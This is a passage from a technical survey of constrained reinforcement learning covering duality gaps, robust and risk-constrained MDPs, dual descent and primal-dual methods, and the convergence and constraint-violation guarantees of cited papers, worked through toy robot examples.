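Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to a limit on the expected cost of every step. They set the cost of safe steps to zero so that these can't offset unsafe ones, which means any policy with zero total cost is safe at every step. But limiting the total to zero leaves no slack, so the optimal Lagrange multiplier may be infinite. Their method adds a penalty on the square of each violation and can increase the penalty's weight during training. They prove that the reward approaches the optimum as this weight goes to infinity, provided that an optimal policy stays within the limit with certainty.

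### Reward and cost under different dynamics

A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly may specify an uncertainty set of possible ones. The goal in a robust CMDP is to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those whose worst-case cost is within the budget, and the two worst cases may come from different transition probabilities.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, construct an example with a gap. It could describe a robot that works in a hall and can withdraw to a side room. Each step in the hall earns 1 and, because people also work there, costs 1. Whenever the robot is in the hall, it tries to leave with probability q. An attempt succeeds with an unknown probability u between 0.25 and 0.75, and after one step in the side room the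 robot returns to the hall. With γ = 0.5, its expected discounted time in the hall is

4/(2 + qu).

Reward is lowest when leaving is easy, and cost is highest when leaving is hard, so the worst-case values are

V_r = 4/(2 + 0.75q) and V_c = 4/(2 + 0.25q).

With a budget of 1.9, the robot must try to leave with probability at least 8/19, or about 0.42, and P* ≈ 1.727. For any multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is largest at q = 0 or q = 1, where it equals 2 − 0.1λ and about 1.455 + 0.122λ, respectively. These lines cross at λ ≈ 2.45, so D* ≈ 1.755. The gap is about 0.027, only 1.6% of P*, and no other budget in this example makes it noticeably larger.

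The numbers in the paper's demonstration are wrong. Ma and colleagues require a minimum discounted time of 1 in the side room, which is equivalent to a budget of 1 for time in the hall. But no policy can guarantee more than 2/9 in the side room, so no policy is feasible. They also report a primal value that exceeds the dual value by 21/22, which weak duality rules out. Their general formulas are correct for feasible thresholds, and a threshold of 0.1 gives the values above. The theorem is therefore right that strong duality can fail, but the gap is much smaller than 21/22.

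Mixing again explains the gap. Suppose that at the start of each episode the robot commits either to never trying to leave, with probability 0.55, or to always trying, with probability 0.45. Its worst-case cost is 1.9 and its worst-case reward is 1.755, which equals D*. For any known u, some stationary policy would match this mixture exactly, but the required q depends on u. Matching the reward at u = 0.75 takes q = 0.373, while matching the cost at u = 0.25 takes q = 0.421, so no stationary policy can do both.

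The designer may find it too pessimistic to use the worst case for both the reward and the cost. Calculating the reward at u = 0.5 and only the cost at its worst case shrinks the gap to about 0.01. The gap would be zero if both used the same u.

### Strong duality for mixtures, and what it costs

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove that robust CMDPs have no duality gap under Slater's condition. Their result is compatible with the example because they allow a different set of policies. Their agent draws a deterministic policy at the start of each episode and follows it throughout, as in the 55–45 mixture. They define the robust value of a mixture as the average of its members' worst-case values, which makes this value linear in the mixing probabilities.

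Ma and colleagues object that this redefines the problem, because the classical result concerns stationary randomised policies. Both theorems are correct. The choice of policy set doesn't affect the best expected reward in a standard CMDP, but it does when the dynamics are uncertain. A designer who can accept drawing a policy at the start of each episode can use the result of Zhang and colleagues, though episodes may differ greatly. In the example, 55% of episodes have a hall time of 2, which is over the budget.

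Even when the duality gap is zero, the problem can be hard to solve for a fixed multiplier λ. Reward and cost have different worst-case dynamics, so the penalized reward r − λc no longer describes a single MDP. Zhang and colleagues prove that the usual greedy methods, which pick the best action in each state from a value function, do not work in general. They give an efficient algorithm for R-contamination uncertainty sets, in which the next state follows the known probabilities, except that with fixed probability R it may be any state.

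Policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps, can also fail by getting stuck at a local optimum, even when the uncertainty set contains only two possible dynamics and the Lagrange multiplier is optimal. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. In their example, the gradients of the objective and the constraint point in opposite directions at the local optimum. The resulting loss is at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), or about 1.7 at γ = 0.9.

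The hall robot is an example of this. At a multiplier of 2.7, never trying to leave (q = 0) gives a Lagrangian of 1.73 and always trying gives 1.78. But a small increase in q from 0 lowers the Lagrangian, so a policy that starts there never improves. Never trying and always trying are both local maxima at all multipliers between about 2.01 and 3.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

Risk measures let a designer limit bad outcomes instead of the average. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share β of outcomes. For a random cost Z, it equals

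CVaR(Z) = min over t of { t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/β }.

Lee and colleagues apply measures of this kind to the costs or rewards of individual steps, weighted by the occupancy measure. Suppose the two-route robot's average cost over the worst half of its steps cannot exceed 0.4. If its share of fast trips is x, this average is 2x up to x = 0.5 and 1 beyond that. The best feasible share is therefore 0.2, and P* = 5.2.

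Multiplying by 10 to match the discounted total gives a budget of 4. In the usual relaxation, the Lagrangian is 10 − 6λ when the robot always goes fast and 4 + 4λ when it never does. These are equal at λ = 0.6, which gives D* = 6.4 and a gap of 1.2. The relaxation overestimates the reward because going fast more than half the time adds nothing to the measured risk.

Fixing the auxiliary variable t brings the duality gap back to zero. The cost of each step becomes t + max(c − t, 0)/β, an ordinary cost whose expected total is linear in ρ. At t = 0, the robot's fast trips cost 2 each, so the constraint is 20x ≤ 4 and both P* and D* are 5.2. Lee and colleagues prove strong duality for each fixed t under Slater's condition, but their method still has to search for the best t because a poor choice lowers the reward. With t = 0.2, the share of fast trips can be at most 0.125 and the reward drops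 to 4.75. The method is exact if the search covers a range of t that includes the best value and satisfies Slater's condition throughout.

This measures the risk of individual steps, not whole episodes, so the constraint can't distinguish a robot that makes one random draw per episode from one that spreads its fast trips evenly. But if episodes never end, the discounted cost over the worst fifth of them is 10 for the first robot and 2 for one that follows a fixed schedule of fast trips with a total discounted cost of 2.

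A designer can limit the CVaR of the total cost per episode by starting each episode with an allowance of t, tracking the remaining allowance in the state, and counting only costs beyond the allowance. For a fixed t, this is again a standard CMDP with a zero duality gap, but the state is larger and the designer must also search over t. Lee and colleagues point out that earlier work on risk limits for episode totals used Lagrangian relaxation without showing how the relaxed problem relates to the original.

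A CVaR limit also bounds the probability of a bad episode. If the average total cost over the worst 5% of episodes is at most b, the total cost exceeds b in at most 5% of all episodes. The converse is false, so a CVaR limit can exclude policies that a direct limit on the probability would allow.

### Searching for an attainable reward

Other methods avoid the dual and search for the best policy in the permitted set. They do not depend on strong duality, but they do not recover the reward lost by excluding mixtures or memory. For the machine, such a method can find the stationary policy that earns 25.7, while a policy with one bit of memory can earn 64.8.

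The epigraph form turns the constrained problem into a series of tests. For a proposed reward y, it asks for the policy that minimises

max{ y − V_r(π), V_c(π) − b },

which is the larger of the reward shortfall and the excess cost. If the minimum is zero or less, some feasible policy earns at least y. A bisection search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values, then finds the largest attainable y. For the machine, y = 25 passes because stopping with probability 0.2 earns 25.7 within the limit. To earn 30, the machine may stop with probability at most 0.16, which raises its expected peak to 0.42, so y = 30 fails. The largest y that passes is P*, whether or not there is a duality gap.

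Kitamura and colleagues proposed this form for robust CMDPs because each policy update uses the gradient of either the reward or a constraint, so the two can't cancel out. They originally claimed that the method finds a policy within ε of the optimum, in both reward and constraint violation, after a number of policy evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. An erratum withdraws this guarantee because the proof wrongly assumed that an adversarial optimisation problem keeps its value when one side's set of options is replaced by its convex hull, which adds all weighted averages of those options. In a simple counterexample, one player chooses y as −1 or 1 to minimise xy, and the other then chooses x between −1 and 1 to maximise it. The value is 1, but it drops to 0 with the convex hull, because the first player can then choose y = 0.

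The error can't be repaired in general. The erratum cites later work by Kitamura and colleagues showing that robust MDPs can have several local minima and that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the others. Any efficient method with a general guarantee must therefore make further assumptions or accept some remaining error. Ma and colleagues still compare their method with the withdrawn 1/ε⁴ result.

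### Switching between reward and safety

In *CRPO* (2020), Xu, Liang and Lan use a simpler rule with no multiplier to learn. If the current policy violates a constraint, the algorithm takes a step to reduce the violated cost. Otherwise, it takes a step to increase the reward. For the machine, this lowers the stopping probability while the limit holds and raises it otherwise, so the probability settles into small oscillations around 0.2. Their analysis also covers neural network policies, with an additional error that shrinks as the network gets wider.

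Ma and colleagues adapt this rule to uncertain dynamics. They point out that oscillation near the limit makes it hard to keep track of good feasible policies. Their algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), remembers the best feasible policy so far and treats its reward as an additional requirement. At each iteration it does one of the following:

- If the policy meets every limit and the reward requirement within a tolerance, RRPO stores it and updates the requirement to its reward.
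- If the policy violates a safety limit by more than the tolerance, RRPO improves the corresponding cost.
- If the policy is safe but its reward is too low, RRPO improves the reward.

After T iterations, the theorem bounds both the loss of reward and the constraint violation by a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest total variation distance between any two transition distributions in the uncertainty set for the same state and action. The theorem assumes accurate estimates of worst-case values and that every policy visits every state often enough, even under its worst-case dynamics. An earlier version of the paper omitted the term proportional to c. Ma and colleagues added it after reviewers' comments exposed a mistake in the proof.

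The error matters because more training doesn't shrink it. In the hall example, c is 0.5, while every policy's worst-case reward lies between 1.45 and 2. An error of that size would cover nearly the whole range, so the guarantee is informative only when the dynamics are known fairly precisely.

In a small grid world, RRPO learned a longer path that stayed safe on slippery ground, while CRPO took the shortest path. This mainly shows the benefit of planning for uncertain dynamics, since CRPO optimised for ground that wasn't slippery. A test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, is more relevant to duality because it compared RRPO with a primal-dual method that also allowed for uncertainty. RRPO earned more reward within the energy limit, but a single environment can't show whether the difference came from a duality gap or from how well each algorithm trained.

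### A single surrogate objective

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replace the search over y with a single objective. In the terms used here, their method minimises

max{ −V_r(π)/β, V_c(π) − b },

where β is a large constant and V_c is the worst-case value of their peak-cost recursion. They assume that rewards lie between −1 and 0, so the first term is never negative. A feasible policy is then judged by its reward alone, while the cost term dominates if a policy exceeds the limit by too much. They prove that the best policy under this objective earns at least as much as the best feasible policy and exceeds the limit by at most ε, provided that β ≥ 1/((1 − γ)ε).

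Subtracting 8 from the machine's rewards and then dividing by 8 puts them in this range, with a reward of −1 for every step after the machine stops. For ε = 0.01, β must be at least 1,000. With β = 1,000, the best stationary policy stops with probability 0.187. In the original units, it earns 27.1 instead of 25.7, and its expected peak is 0.407. A designer who can't accept any excess over the limit can lower the limit by ε before training.

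The proof applies only to the exact optimum of the surrogate, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues leave the convergence of their neural network algorithm to future work. The practical value of the guarantee also depends on β. For the CartPole task, where a cart must balance a pole and stay near the centre, they used β = 25 and a peak limit of 2. The theorem would allow an excess of 0.4 at γ = 0.9, but 4 at γ = 0.99, twice the limit.

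In CartPole tests with gravity changed after training, the policy trained with the surrogate under varying gravity kept its peak cost at zero, while the primal-dual policy exceeded the limit. The primal-dual policy had trained under fixed gravity, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. In a closer comparison, with both methods trained under fixed gravity, the surrogate met the peak limit and earned more reward than the primal-dual method. In HalfCheetah, the primal-dual baseline limited cumulative cost instead of peak cost. Because it was solving a different problem, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of a duality gap.

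## Learning the price and the policy together

When a designer can't calculate the best price in advance, an algorithm has to learn it from measured costs while also learning a policy. Dual descent finds the best policy at the current price before each price change, while primal-dual learning updates the policy only once per price change.

### Dual descent

Dual descent works as follows:

1. Start with a price λ ≥ 0, often 0, and choose a step size η > 0.
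2. Solve the ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. Call the best policy π.
3. Measure its cost V_c(π).
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − b)).
5. Store π, return to step 2 and repeat for T rounds.

Step 4 raises the price after a round over budget and lowers it after a round under budget. To see why this minimises the dual function, recall that the Lagrangian of a fixed policy is a straight line in the price. At another price λ′, the policy π therefore has the Lagrangian d(λ) + (b − V_c(π))(λ′ − λ), and d(λ′) is at least as large:

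d(λ′) ≥ d(λ) + (b − V_c(π))(λ′ − λ).

A slope with this property is called a subgradient. It plays the role of a derivative at kinks, where the dual function has none. To minimise d, the algorithm moves against the subgradient, from λ to λ + η(V_c(π) − b), and the maximum with 0 keeps the price from becoming negative. Setting λ′ = λ* in the inequality shows that

(V_c(π) − b)(λ* − λ) ≥ d(λ) − D* ≥ 0,

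so a step from a price that isn't optimal always goes towards λ*, though it may go too far.

### The robot's price cycle

Suppose the two-route robot starts at a price of 0 with η = 0.05 and takes the slow route when the two are tied. A round of fast trips costs 10, which is 8 over budget, and raises the price by 0.4. A round of slow trips costs 0, which is 2 under budget, and lowers the price by 0.1.

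| Round | Price λ | Policy | V_r | V_c | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always fast | 10 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | always fast | 10 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | never fast | 4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | never fast | 4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | never fast | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | always fast | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.9 | never fast | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | never fast | 4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.7 | never fast | 4 | 0 | 0.6 |
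| 10 | 0.6 | never fast | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

Rounds 6 to 10 then repeat forever. One round in five is fast, so the average cost is 2 and the average reward is 5.2. These averages equal the cost and reward of the best feasible policy, but no single round has that cost or that reward.

The average cost has to come out near the budget. Each update raises the price by at least η(V_c − b), so adding up T updates from a starting price of 0 gives

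average of (V_c − b) ≤ λ_T/(ηT),

where λ_T is the price after T rounds. If the price stays bounded, the average excess shrinks to zero. After 100 rounds, the robot has been fast in 21 of them, and its average cost is 2.1. The extra 0.1 comes from the first five rounds, which include two fast ones.

The price doesn't settle either. It averages 0.7 over the cycle, so a designer who took this average as the reward gained per unit of budget would overestimate that reward by 0.1.

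### Step size and cap

With a smaller step, the price cycles over a narrower range but takes longer to reach it. With η = 0.005, the price eventually cycles between 0.59 and 0.63, with an average of 0.61. But the robot first goes fast for 15 rounds in a row, and its average cost after 100 rounds is 3.2 instead of 2.1. The usual compromise is to make η proportional to 1/√T, which balances the slow start against the width of the cycle.

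Large steps can also lose reward by skipping over useful prices. Suppose the robot has a third, medium route with reward 0.6 and cost 0.2 per trip. Always taking it costs exactly 2 and earns 6, which is now the best feasible reward. This policy is optimal at any price between 0.5 and 1. With η = 0.05, the price goes from 0 to 0.4 to 0.8 and stays there. With η = 0.5, if ties go to the slow route, the price goes from 0 to 4, 3, 2, 1 and back to 0. The robot then never takes the medium route, and its average reward is only 5.2.

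Many methods also cap the price, which keeps the penalised reward r − λc within known limits. The cap must be high enough above λ* to let the price overshoot. With η = 0.05 and a cap of 0.6, the price alternates between 0.5 and 0.6, so the robot goes fast in every other round and its average cost is 5. The average cost falls to 3.3 with a cap of 0.7 and to 2.5 with a cap of 0.8, and caps of 0.9 or more have no effect.

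Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, give a formula for how many rounds are enough. For one budget, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, a cap U above λ* and an error of at most ε in both average reward and average cost, it is

T = (4U²/(ε²(1 − γ)²)) · (1 + 1/(U − λ*)²), with η = U(1 − γ)/√T.

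For the robot with ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2 million rounds with a cap of 0.7, 200,000 with a cap of 1.6 and 4 million with a cap of 10, so a cap can be too tight or too loose. These figures cover the worst case, and the robot needs far fewer rounds. With η = 0.05 and no cap, its average excess cost stays at or below 0.1 from round 180 on.

Faster methods can find the price when there are only a few budgets. For a single budget, the sign of V_c − b shows whether λ* is above or below the current price, so a designer can halve the range of possible prices each round. Ten rounds narrow a range from 0 to 3 down to a width of 0.003. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to several budgets with a cutting-plane method. The number of price changes grows roughly in proportion to the number of budgets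 and only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

Gladin and colleagues' method adds a small bonus for randomness to the reward, so that each price has a unique best policy that changes smoothly with the price. It also assumes that the effect of the starting state fades quickly under every policy. Changing the price fewer times doesn't necessarily reduce the data needed, because the method has to find the policy very accurately in each round. In their own comparison, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴, versus 1/ε³ for one of the primal-dual methods they consider.

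### One policy step per price change

Dual descent solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round, which is rarely practical with neural networks. Primal-dual learning avoids this:

1. Start with any policy and a price, and choose a step size for each.
2. Run the current policy for some episodes to estimate its cost and how small changes to it would affect the Lagrangian.
3. Change the policy by one step that improves the Lagrangian at the current price.
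4. Update the price as in dual descent, and keep it between 0 and the cap.
5. Return to step 2.

In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) train an agent to earn reward while staying close to expert demonstrations that respect unstated limits. They formulate the method as dual descent but replace the full policy search with a single gradient step. They also warn that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the initial value of the multiplier.

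The shortcut makes convergence harder to prove, since the measured cost no longer belongs to the best policy at the current price, and the Lagrangian isn't concave in the policy. Ding and colleagues solve this problem for the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities instead of the parameters. For a policy stored as a table, the step has a simple form. In each state, it multiplies the probability of every action by

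exp(η₁A(s, a)/(1 − γ))

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here η₁ is the policy's step size, and A(s, a) is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice at the current price.

Let ξ be the slack of some policy that is strictly within the budget. With rewards and costs between 0 and 1 and suitable step sizes, the theorem states that after T iterations

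P* − average of V_r ≤ 7/((1 − γ)²√T),

average of V_c − b ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ)/((1 − γ)²√T).

Both averages are over all T policies produced during training. Because the occupancy measures form a convex set, some single policy has exactly these average values, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the last policy does. A policy step improves the combination of reward and multiplier-weighted cost, but it may still lower the reward or raise the cost.

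The bounds don't depend on the number of states or actions. For an ordinary projected policy gradient, Ding and colleagues could prove only a rate of 1/T^(1/4), with a factor that grows with the numbers of states and actions. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many iterations, rather than four times as many.

The constants are large, however. For the two-route robot, where γ = 0.9 and ξ = 2, the bounds are 700/√T for reward and 900/√T for cost. No value in this example exceeds 10, so the bounds are uninformative until T reaches several thousand, and guaranteeing an excess cost of at most 0.1 takes 81 million iterations.

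The theorem also shows why the cap C should be well above λ*. A policy that exceeds the budget by v has a reward of at most P* + λ*v. If the proof shows that this reward, minus a penalty of Cv, is at least P* − δ, then (C − λ*)v is at most δ. When C is at least 2λ*, v is therefore at most 2δ/C. Since λ* is unknown, Ding and colleagues set the cap to 2/((1 − γ)ξ), which is always at least 2λ*. For the robot, this cap is 10.

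### What function approximation adds

When the policy has fewer parameters than a table would, Ding and colleagues prove the same 1/√T rate, but two errors remain however long training lasts. The estimation error comes from estimating action values from a limited number of samples, and it shrinks with more samples per iteration. The transfer error arises because the algorithm fits these values in states the current policy visits, while the proof requires them to be accurate in states the optimal policy visits. More data cannot remove this error if the model is too simple.

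The theorem multiplies both errors by large factors. Suppose a problem has two actions, γ = 0.9 and ξ = 2, and its action values have a typical transfer error of only 0.001. The bound then allows a permanent loss of 0.57 in reward and an excess of 0.11 in cost. A restricted set of policies may also have a duality gap, and the analysis includes any resulting loss in the approximation error instead of estimating it separately.

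If the algorithm has to estimate everything from simulated runs, the number of runs it needs grows as 1/ε⁴. This improves on the 1/ε⁶ in an earlier version of the analysis, but each tenfold gain in accuracy still takes 10,000 times as many runs.

### Why cost and price oscillate

The price depends on past violations, so it responds late. As an example, suppose the two-route robot learns by natural policy gradient with η₁ = 0.1. Each round multiplies the odds of a fast trip by e^(0.6 − λ), so the odds rise when the price is below 0.6 and fall when it is above. The price starts at 0 and the share of fast trips starts at 0.5. The price step is again 0.05.

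| Round | Price λ | Share of fast trips | V_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 1.74 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 22 | 0.56 | below 0.001 | about 0 |
| 28 | 0 | below 0.001 | about 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.24 | 2.4 |

The cost peaks just as the price passes 0.6. Because the cost is still far over budget, the price keeps rising until the cost falls below 2, and by then the price is nearly three times λ*. The robot avoids the fast route for the next 31 rounds, long enough for the price to fall to zero, and then the cost exceeds the budget again. Over the first 39 rounds, the average cost is 1.45 and the average reward is 4.87. The reward is below 5.2 partly because the price can't fall below zero, so some of the unused budget has no effect on the price.

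Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace this pattern, familiar to control engineers, to the usual price update, which is integral control and so reacts to the accumulated sum of past errors. They observed the same delay when training a simulated four-legged robot, with the price lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle throughout.

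Their analysis draws on earlier work that treats smooth constrained optimisation as an oscillator, like a weight on a spring. The damping comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. The two-route robot has hardly any damping because its reward and cost are both linear in its share of fast trips.

Stooke and colleagues add damping through the price. A PID controller sets its output from three terms, which here gives

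λ = max(0, K_I · (sum of past violations) + K_P · (V_c − b) + K_D · (recent change in V_c)),

where a violation is V_c − b and counts as negative when the policy is under budget. The proportional term, with weight K_P, charges for the current violation immediately and withdraws the charge as soon as the violation ends. The derivative term, with weight K_D, raises the price while the cost is still climbing, possibly before it reaches the budget. It can also make learning unstable.

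Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.2 to the robot's update removes most of the swing. The share of fast trips never rises above 0.5, drops below 0.2 in round 10, reaches a low of 0.17 and then returns towards 0.2. The violations before the cost first falls below the budget add up to 14, compared with 35 without the term.

A quadratic penalty on violations also adds damping, but it changes the policy's objective and introduces a curvature term that may counteract the damping. The PID method changes only the update rule for the Lagrange multiplier. Its theory is less complete, because the oscillator analysis assumes smooth functions and continuous time, and Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous study of the new terms to future work.

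Another remedy for the delay is to change the price much more slowly than the policy, and many convergence proofs require this. As Stooke and colleagues note, the agent may then violate the constraint many times before the penalty takes full effect. The theorem by Ding and colleagues uses a price step of 2(1 − γ)/√T. If the robot trains for the 81 million iterations that guarantee an excess of at most 0.1, the price takes about 3,400 iterations to rise from 0 to 0.6. During those iterations, the robot goes fast on almost every trip.

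### Violations that cancel out

These violations harm nobody in a simulator, but they matter when a real robot learns while it works. In each five-round cycle of dual descent, the fast round is 8 over budget and each of the four slow rounds is 2 under, so the signed violations add up to zero, but the positive violations alone add up to 8.

Researchers measure such losses by regret, the total shortfall over training compared with the best feasible policy. A regret bound is sublinear if the total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average loss shrinks to zero. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two versions for K episodes with policies π₁, …, π_K:

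weak violation = Σ (V_c(π_k) − b),

strong violation = Σ max(0, V_c(π_k) − b).

Reward regret has weak and strong versions too. After 1,000 rounds of dual descent with η = 0.05, the robot's weak violation is 10 and its strong violation is 1,608. The weak total never exceeds 18, while the strong total keeps growing by 1.6 per round. An algorithm can therefore satisfy an excellent weak bound even when one policy in five incurs five times the budgeted cost. Müller and colleagues compare this to crashing a vehicle into a wall and then driving too cautiously in the next episode.

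A CMDP also permits this pattern, as with the robot that draws one policy per episode, but the robot's designer knows in advance how often each policy will be drawn. During learning, the violations often come first, and a designer who stops training early may never see the cautious rounds that were supposed to balance them.

Until recently, every known guarantee for an efficient primal-dual method allowed this cancellation, and many newer ones still do. For long-run averages, the algorithm by Yu and colleagues improves the bounds on both regret and violation over T steps from order T^(3/4) to T^(2/3), but the violation bound is on the signed total. Ignoring constants, each bound falls from about 32,000 to 10,000 after a million steps, but neither violation bound limits how far the agent can exceed the budget before making up for it.

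Müller and colleagues proved the first sublinear strong bound for an efficient primal-dual algorithm in an unknown CMDP. They add τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the Lagrangian, along with τλ²/2. The entropy term makes the best policy unique and lets it change gradually with the price, so small price changes no longer switch the robot between always fast and never fast. With the second term, the price update becomes

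λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(V_c − b),

again restricted to the range between 0 and a cap, so part of the old price fades in every round. Together the two terms damp the oscillations, and the policies themselves approach a solution, not just their average.

The extra terms also shift the solution slightly. The price stops changing when V_c = b + τλ, so the cost exceeds the budget whenever the price is positive. For the two-route robot, the cost there is 2.07 with τ = 0.1 and 2.006 with τ = 0.01. But a smaller τ slows learning, because each round multiplies the distance to the solution by about 1 − ητ. With η = 0.05, halving that distance takes about 140 rounds at τ = 0.1 and 1,400 at τ = 0.01. Müller and colleagues therefore choose τ according to the number of episodes.

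The proof covers finite problems with episodes of fixed length. In small simulations, the algorithm's strong regret grew sublinearly, while the strong regret of unregularised methods did not. Algorithms based on linear programming already had strong guarantees, but they are harder to scale to large problems. A sublinear strong bound means most episodes in a long run violate the budget only slightly, but it doesn't rule out serious violations early on.

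### Tightening the budget

The simplest way to compensate for the remaining errors is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. If the robot trains with a budget of 1.8 instead of 2, the best reward falls from 5.2 to 5.08. This loss of 0.12 is λ* times the margin of 0.2. Dual descent with η = 0.05 then brings the average cost below 2 after about 100 rounds and keeps it there, although each fast round still has a cost of 10.

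In published results, "zero violation" often means zero in this average sense. Ding and colleagues show that a margin proportional to the target error ε is enough to remove the average violation without changing the 1/√T rate. Bai and colleagues use the same idea in a method that learns from a simulator and needs a number of samples that grows as 1/ε². The best earlier method with zero violation needed 1/ε⁵ but no simulator. Bai and colleagues' guarantee applies to the policy their method returns, which is based on the average of the occupancy measures found during training.

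*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to concave objectives and convex costs. The paper also compares its sample bound with the minimum number of samples that any zero-violation algorithm for ordinary CMDPs needs in the worst case, and the two differ by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9.

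As with long-run averages, strict compliance takes more data than approximate compliance. For a single budget, Buckley and colleagues' bound for strict compliance is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²), where ζ is the largest slack any policy has. This factor is 25 for the two-route robot, where ζ = 2. With several budgets, the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of budgets if small violations are acceptable, and to the cube of that number if they are not.

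### Staying within the budget during training

To avoid violating the constraint in any training episode, an algorithm needs a safe policy to start from and a cautious estimate of each new policy's cost. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) combines these in OptPess-LP, which uses optimistic estimates of reward to encourage exploration and pessimistic estimates of cost. It starts with a policy whose cost is known to be below the budget, and tries others only once even the high-end estimates of their costs are within the budget.

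Suppose the two-route robot knows only that a fast trip costs between 0.8 and 1.2 on average. To stay within its budget even if the cost is 1.2, it can take the fast route on at most 1/6 of its trips, which earns a reward of 5.0. Once the upper estimate falls to 1.02, that share can rise to 0.196 and the reward to 5.18. The robot loses some reward while it learns, but with high probability its expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The total loss over K episodes grows only as √K.

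OptPess-LP finds policies by solving a linear program with one unknown for each combination of state, action and time step. With 10,000 states, five actions and ten steps, that is 500,000 unknowns. A second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, avoids the linear program by adding a safety margin to the constraint and learning a Lagrange multiplier, so each update takes about as much computation as an ordinary policy gradient step for a tabular policy. It doesn't need to be given a safe policy, although one must exist. The tradeoff is that it violates the budget in its early episodes, but the total violation stays bounded however long training continues.

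## Choosing which policy to deploy

A learning algorithm can find the optimal multiplier λ* and the best feasible reward P* without finding a feasible policy that earns P*. In the two-route robot example, the routes tie at λ* = 0.6, so a solver that maximises r − λc may return "always fast", which has a cost of 10 against a budget of 2, or "never fast", which earns only 4 when 5.2 is possible within the budget.

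A multiplier very close to λ* doesn't help either. At λ = 0.5999, the dual function is within 0.001 of its minimum, but the only policy that maximizes the Lagrangian is to always go fast.

### Too many maximisers

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that when the gap is zero, every optimal policy of the CMDP also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. This holds because an optimal policy is feasible, so its Lagrangian at λ* is at least its reward P*, and with a zero gap no policy's Lagrangian at λ* exceeds P*.

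A policy that maximises the Lagrangian at λ* need not be optimal for the constrained problem, and the set of maximisers may be much larger than the set of optimal policies. When λ* is positive, a maximiser can be optimal only if its cost equals the budget, by complementary slackness.

Such ties are common. For every multiplier λ, some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian, so if every optimal policy of the CMDP is stochastic, there must be a tie at λ*. In that case, a solver that returns only deterministic policies will not return an optimal one at any λ.

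The problem disappears if the maximiser is unique. For example, when the robot has a medium route (reward 0.6 and cost 0.2 per trip), always taking it is the only best policy for any multiplier strictly between 0.5 and 1. If several policies tie for the maximum, fixing the multiplier fails even at its optimal value. Ding, Wei and colleagues note in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that researchers often call this mistake the scalarization fallacy.

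### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that patrols three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2. From R1 or R2 it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least 1/3 of its time in R1 and at least 1/3 in R2, and it receives a reward of 1 for every step in R0. If each step outside R1 has a cost of 1, the R1 requirement becomes a budget of 2/3 on the long-run average cost. The R2 requirement becomes a second budget of the same form.

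The solution is to pick each available action with probability 1/2, so the agent spends 1/3 of its time in each place. No policy can earn more than 1/3 per step, since the requirements take up the other two thirds of the time.

Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the Lagrange multipliers on the two costs. Apart from a constant, a step is worth 1 in R0, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2.

- If both prices are below 1, the agent returns to R0 whenever it can and spends half of its time there. That leaves only half for R1 and R2 together, when they need two thirds.
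- If λ₁ is above 1 and also above λ₂, the agent stays in R1 forever. If λ₂ is the larger, it stays in R2.
- If both prices are exactly 1, every step is worth 1 wherever the agent is, so every policy is a maximiser.

The multipliers (1, 1) solve the dual problem, and the dual value there is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which equals P*. The duality gap is zero, but the designer still has to search the entire set of policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write that this search is as hard as the original problem.

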